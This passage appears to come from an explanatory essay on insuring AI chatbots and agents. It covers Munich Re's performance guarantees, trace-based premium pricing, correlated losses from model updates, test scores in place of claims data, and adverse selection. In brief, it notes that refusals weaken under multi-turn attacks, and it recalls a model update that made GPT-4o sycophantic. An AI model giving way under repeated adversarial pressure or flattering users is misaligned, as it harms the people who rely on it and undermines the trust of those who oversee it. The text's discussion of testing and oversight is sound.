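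Model updates are harder because the airline may not know about them. According to Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, an insurer can pause the guarantee, change the accuracy threshold or change the fee when a foundation model, the general model underneath a product, gets worse. A pause protects the insurer but leaves the customer without cover just when failures become more likely.

Shorter contracts are another option. In Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's simplest case, the best contract length is √(2*C*/*s*), where *C* is the cost of retraining the model and renewing the contract, and *s* is how fast the annual cost of the added risk grows. If retraining and renewal cost $5,000 and the annual cost of the added risk grows by $10,000 each year, the contract should last one year. If that annual cost grows four times as fast, the contract should last six months. But this calculation assumes the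 model gets worse gradually, and a chatbot can get much worse suddenly. Requiring a new test before any major change would suit a chatbot better.

A certificate based on ordinary questions fails against hostile users. Trout and colleagues recommend testing with attacks that continue over many messages, because a refusal that holds at the first prompt often weakens by the tenth. An insurer can learn from these tests what an attacker could achieve, but not how many people will try. It can set a low coverage limit for provoked statements, or require the bot to pass a customer to an employee after repeated attempts. VALID has an advantage here because its bound on each reply still holds under attack and when the main model changes.

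### How Munich Re prices a performance guarantee

Munich Re has more experience pricing AI errors than most insurers, and it describes its method in general terms. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff first examine how a developer builds, monitors and updates a model. They then use past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The model's quality and stability determine the premium. Prosiegel adds that the review covers stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data.

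It makes sense to focus on stability. Suppose a vendor's bot is 95% accurate. A random sample of 1,000 answers would measure this to within about 1.4 percentage points. Over a million answers, luck alone would rarely move the accuracy by more than 0.05 points. If the vendor guarantees 90% accuracy, the insurer pays only if the bot or the questions it receives change. The premium therefore depends mainly on the chance of such a change, which a certificate of today's accuracy doesn't measure.

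Negotiating the threshold also gives the insurer some control over its risk. Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, offers up to €15 million of this cover. Dennis Bertram, its head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold is "defined individually for each risk." Lowering it makes a payment less likely and leaves the customer to cover losses from more of the errors.

Munich Re considers performance cover suitable for frequent, inexpensive errors, which are the kind tests can measure. A liability policy with a high deductible instead covers only large losses. According to the Geneva Association, some insurers are also experimenting with policies that pay a preset amount when a specified AI failure occurs. The insurer then knows how much it will pay for each failure, although that amount may be far more or less than the customer lost.

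Munich Re wants a chatbot evaluated on a single task, with restricted topics and a clear definition of a false answer. The tests should cover the full range of questions or a representative sample. Munich Re would then pay if the bot fell short of the agreed standard and caused damage. These conditions suit a bot that only answers baggage questions much better than a general assistant. They don't help much when a bot answers 99.9% of questions correctly but defames a supplier in one of its other answers.

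Berger, of Munich Re, told Computer Weekly that the company regards hallucination as an error like those it already insures, and that its pricing approach works for any "black box model." Munich Re's published research is narrower. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024), partly written by Munich Re staff, compares methods of estimating the probability that a classifier is wrong. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so its errors are much easier to define and count than a chatbot's.

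### Insurance that requires a safer setting

An insurer can reduce the uncertainty by controlling how the customer runs its AI. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki study programs that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer. The program scores each image and flags those that reach a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms.

The most accurate threshold can be dangerous. If 0.8% of the women screened have cancer, a program that clears everyone is 99.2% accurate and misses every case. In the study, a false alarm in screening costs $1,191, while a paid claim over a missed cancer typically costs $250,000. Choosing the threshold to maximize accuracy rather than to limit the worst losses raised the CVaR by 77% in screening and by 297% in diagnostic testing, where more of the patients had cancer.

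Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that insurers require the threshold with the lowest CVaR. The developer would log the threshold used for each decision, and the insurer could refuse claims over decisions made at any other threshold. Companies with poorly chosen thresholds gained the most from such insurance, mainly because it made them change the threshold. Some companies whose thresholds were already partly adjusted lost money under a strict requirement. These results come from simulated losses based on malpractice statistics, since there were no claims against the algorithms themselves.

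VALID has a similar setting, *k*, which controls how strictly it checks replies. An insurer could require a particular *k* and verify it from the logs. But the insurer pays for harmful answers, not false refusals, so it would prefer a stricter setting than the airline's customers would. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki avoid this problem by counting the cost of false alarms when they choose the threshold, even though the insurer doesn't pay it. An airline should ask its insurer to count false refusals in the same way. Most chatbots also have no single setting like this, because their safety depends on instructions, documents and filters together.

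### Pricing from a bot's logs

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an AI agent's *trace*, the log of its actions, to price insurance for each task, a method it calls trace-economic underwriting. Fixed rules score each action on whether anyone can reverse it, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens, and how clearly a loss would be the agent's doing. Reversibility matters most, so an action that only reads a file scores zero, however uncertain the agent is. The method then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim.

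In one worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Nine of its ten actions carry little or no risk, but in the other it changes the database without a trial run. The estimated chance of a loss is 22.1% and the estimated amount at stake is $29,200, so the expected loss is about $6,450. To set the premium, Xu and colleagues increase the expected loss by 5%, then add $50 for expenses and 30% of the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, which is about $18,330. The premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss.

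In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, an insurer that charged every customer of a product the same price misestimated expected loss by $17,700 on average. Pricing from traces cut the error to $569.

The simulation made this result likely. It assigned each task a probability of failure and then generated the trace from that probability, with some random noise, so the trace was bound to contain useful information. In the simulation, the estimated and true probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 means identical order. On 5,000 real runs by coding agents, the trace score distinguished a riskier run from a safer one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

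Synthetic data can show that a formula works if its assumptions are true, but not how often real customers file claims, what courts award, or whether real logs predict either. Xu and colleagues based their loss amounts on public incidents, but they accept that their results compare pricing methods and don't establish actual rates.

A second expert checked 300 labels on real coding traces and accepted 295 unchanged. This agreement supports the scoring rules more than the dollar amounts. The expert rated the explanation of the loss fully adequate for 53.7% of the traces and partly adequate for the rest.

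The traces may be more useful for preventing losses. Xu and colleagues used them to decide when to pause an agent for review in 1,000 real coding runs. This reduced the estimated CVaR by 72% while interrupting 18.8% of the runs. More accurate pricing alone left the CVaR unchanged because it only affected who paid what.

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many past tasks an insurer needs before traces reliably improve its prices. The number is roughly proportional to

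*B*⁴ · *R*⁴ · *d* / *Δ*²

*B* is the largest possible claim, *R* limits the size of the measurements taken from a trace, and *d* is the number of those measurements. *Δ* is how much the extra information could improve prices in principle. If nothing else changes, doubling the largest claim multiplies the required data by 16, so a low policy limit reduces that requirement. A defined role, with fixed tasks and permissions, keeps *d* small. Xu and colleagues conclude that their method suits only agents with such a role. But the theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, which may be more than insurers need, so it doesn't prove that they can never price a general-purpose agent.

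A baggage bot seems to qualify because it has a defined role, but an off-scope statement departs from that role. Software can reliably stop the bot from issuing refunds, but no permission setting stops it from recommending a dose of blood thinner. The insurer's records of baggage questions would be little help in assessing that claim. The rules also discount harm from advice, so the method suits a bot that can pay £400 by itself better than one that can only promise the money.

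### Losses that arrive together

Insurers rely on averages. If 1,000 airlines have independent losses, the variance of their average loss is one thousandth of the variance for a single airline, and the insurer can predict its total payout fairly well. Xu and colleagues consider what happens when all the customers share a possible cause of loss, such as a faulty model update. The update goes wrong with probability *q*, and each customer's expected loss then rises from *I*, the ordinary amount, to *S*. As the insurer adds customers, the variance of the average loss approaches

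*q*(1 − *q*) · (*S* − *I*)²

The number of customers doesn't appear in this expression, so the insurer can't remove the remaining risk by selling more policies.

Suppose each customer loses $20,000 in an ordinary year and $1 million in a year with a faulty update, and the chance of a faulty update is 1% a year. The expected annual loss is $29,800 per customer, but the standard deviation of the average loss across customers is about $97,500. With 1,000 customers, the insurer would pay $20 million in an ordinary year and $1 billion in a year with a faulty update.

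If every airline's bot has a certificate and the ordinary losses disappear, the expected loss falls by two-thirds, to $10,000. The standard deviation rises slightly, to about $99,500. The insurer needs almost as much capital as before because the certificates don't reduce the risk from the shared update.

Three model providers supply most of the market, so an update of this kind is a realistic concern. Trout and colleagues recall that in 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had become sycophantic. They think developers have some protection because each provider sells several kinds of model and most developers keep a second provider as a backup. A backup helps if a model stops working, but much less if the model keeps answering and nobody notices that the answers are wrong.

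Court decisions can also cause correlated losses, a risk that no chatbot test can measure. If Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirms the Aesthetify ruling, every company with a customer service bot in Germany will immediately face a clearer risk of injunctions.

Besides limiting what they pay, insurers can exclude losses that originate in the foundation model, including its hallucinations, as Trout and colleagues recommend. This exclusion could leave an airline without cover for much of what it wanted to insure. To claim for a false answer, the airline would have to show that the answer came from its own documents or instructions. It would need detailed logs, and it might also have to run the same question through the model without those documents or instructions.

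### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers don't have to wait for a long claims history. They propose using evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data," with realistic tests to estimate how often a system fails and red teaming to estimate how badly. These tests measure the customer's current system, whereas past claims would come from bots with very different safeguards, many built on models that companies no longer use.

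They also cite older examples. Nuclear insurers set fairly accurate rates in the 1970s with very little accident data, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to engineers who inspected the plants. American property insurers charge less in towns that score well on a standard assessment of fire protection. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for strong security.

Many underwriters have chosen to exclude AI instead. An underwriter may accept test results showing that one bot is safer than another and still not know whether to charge $5,000 or $50,000 for a $1 million limit. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company. In his view, they can't readily price a model provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk."

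The two sides disagree less than it seems. Trout and colleagues call it prudent to exclude AI from older policies, whose premiums did not account for AI risks, and want insurers to sell separate cover. The main disagreement is about whether test scores are good enough to price that cover.

Nobody has yet published evidence that chatbot test scores predict insurance claims. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn which tests predict claims best during an early period of frequent audits, so the first customers will buy cover before anyone knows which tests those are. Their evidence from cyber insurance is also weaker than it looks. They report that the quarter of insurers with the lowest claims relative to premiums did far better than the market, and attribute much of this to careful selection and prevention. But they grouped the insurers by that same ratio, so a gap between the top quarter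 and the market was inevitable.

When insurers lack claims data, they usually start with low coverage limits and raise them as data accumulates. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so old claims soon become a poor guide. This objection is stronger for an agent that runs a company's accounts than for a bot that explains baggage rules. The bot's model may change, but its job and the cost of a wrong answer stay much the same, so claims data on severity should remain useful for years. Insurers could then use test scores to estimate the frequency of errors, which changes quickly.

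### Adverse selection and the certifier's fee

Suppose two airlines want insurance for their chatbots. One bot causes one $2,000 claim a year, and the other causes ten. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both airlines the average, $11,000. The safer airline declines, since it expects to lose only $2,000, and the insurer has to charge the other $20,000. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

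Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. With a single price for each product, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial companies received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers left, and the price rose. No company would pay $17,000 to insure a routine task, so the direction of the result is more informative than the amounts.

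A certificate could prevent this if it distinguished the two bots, but a small test doesn't. If each bot handles a million conversations a year and every failure leads to a claim, the safer bot has a 99.7% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, and the riskier bot has a 97% chance. With 300,000 tests, the chances fall to 74% and 5%, so the insurer would learn a lot from a clean result.

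The airline could also run ten sets of tests privately and submit only the best results. The insurer can ask for every result or choose the questions itself. Trout and colleagues recommend meaningfully lower premiums for companies that give testers deeper access to their systems.

Certifiers can also have an incentive to be lenient. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain sell AI assurance services. Trout and colleagues believe that few, if any, are certified by the national accreditation body, and point out that these firms have little money at stake if their assessments are wrong. If a certificate lowers the riskier airline's premium from $20,000 to $2,000, the airline would pay a lenient certifier up to $18,000 a year for it. The insurer would then lose $18,000 a year on the policy.

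An insurer that chooses and pays the certifier has a better reason to want an honest result. If the insurer also earns fees from certification, it faces the conflict of interest that AIUC acknowledges, and it collects those fees immediately while claims may take years. An agency that issues policies on behalf of other insurers may bear little of the loss unless its commission depends on claims.

The certifier could instead agree to pay a tenth of the claims against any bot it approves. It would then pay $2,000 a year if it approved the riskier bot and $200 if it approved the safer one, so it would have some reason to run the 300,000 tests. But a small certifier couldn't pay its share if one faulty update hit hundreds of its customers in the same week.
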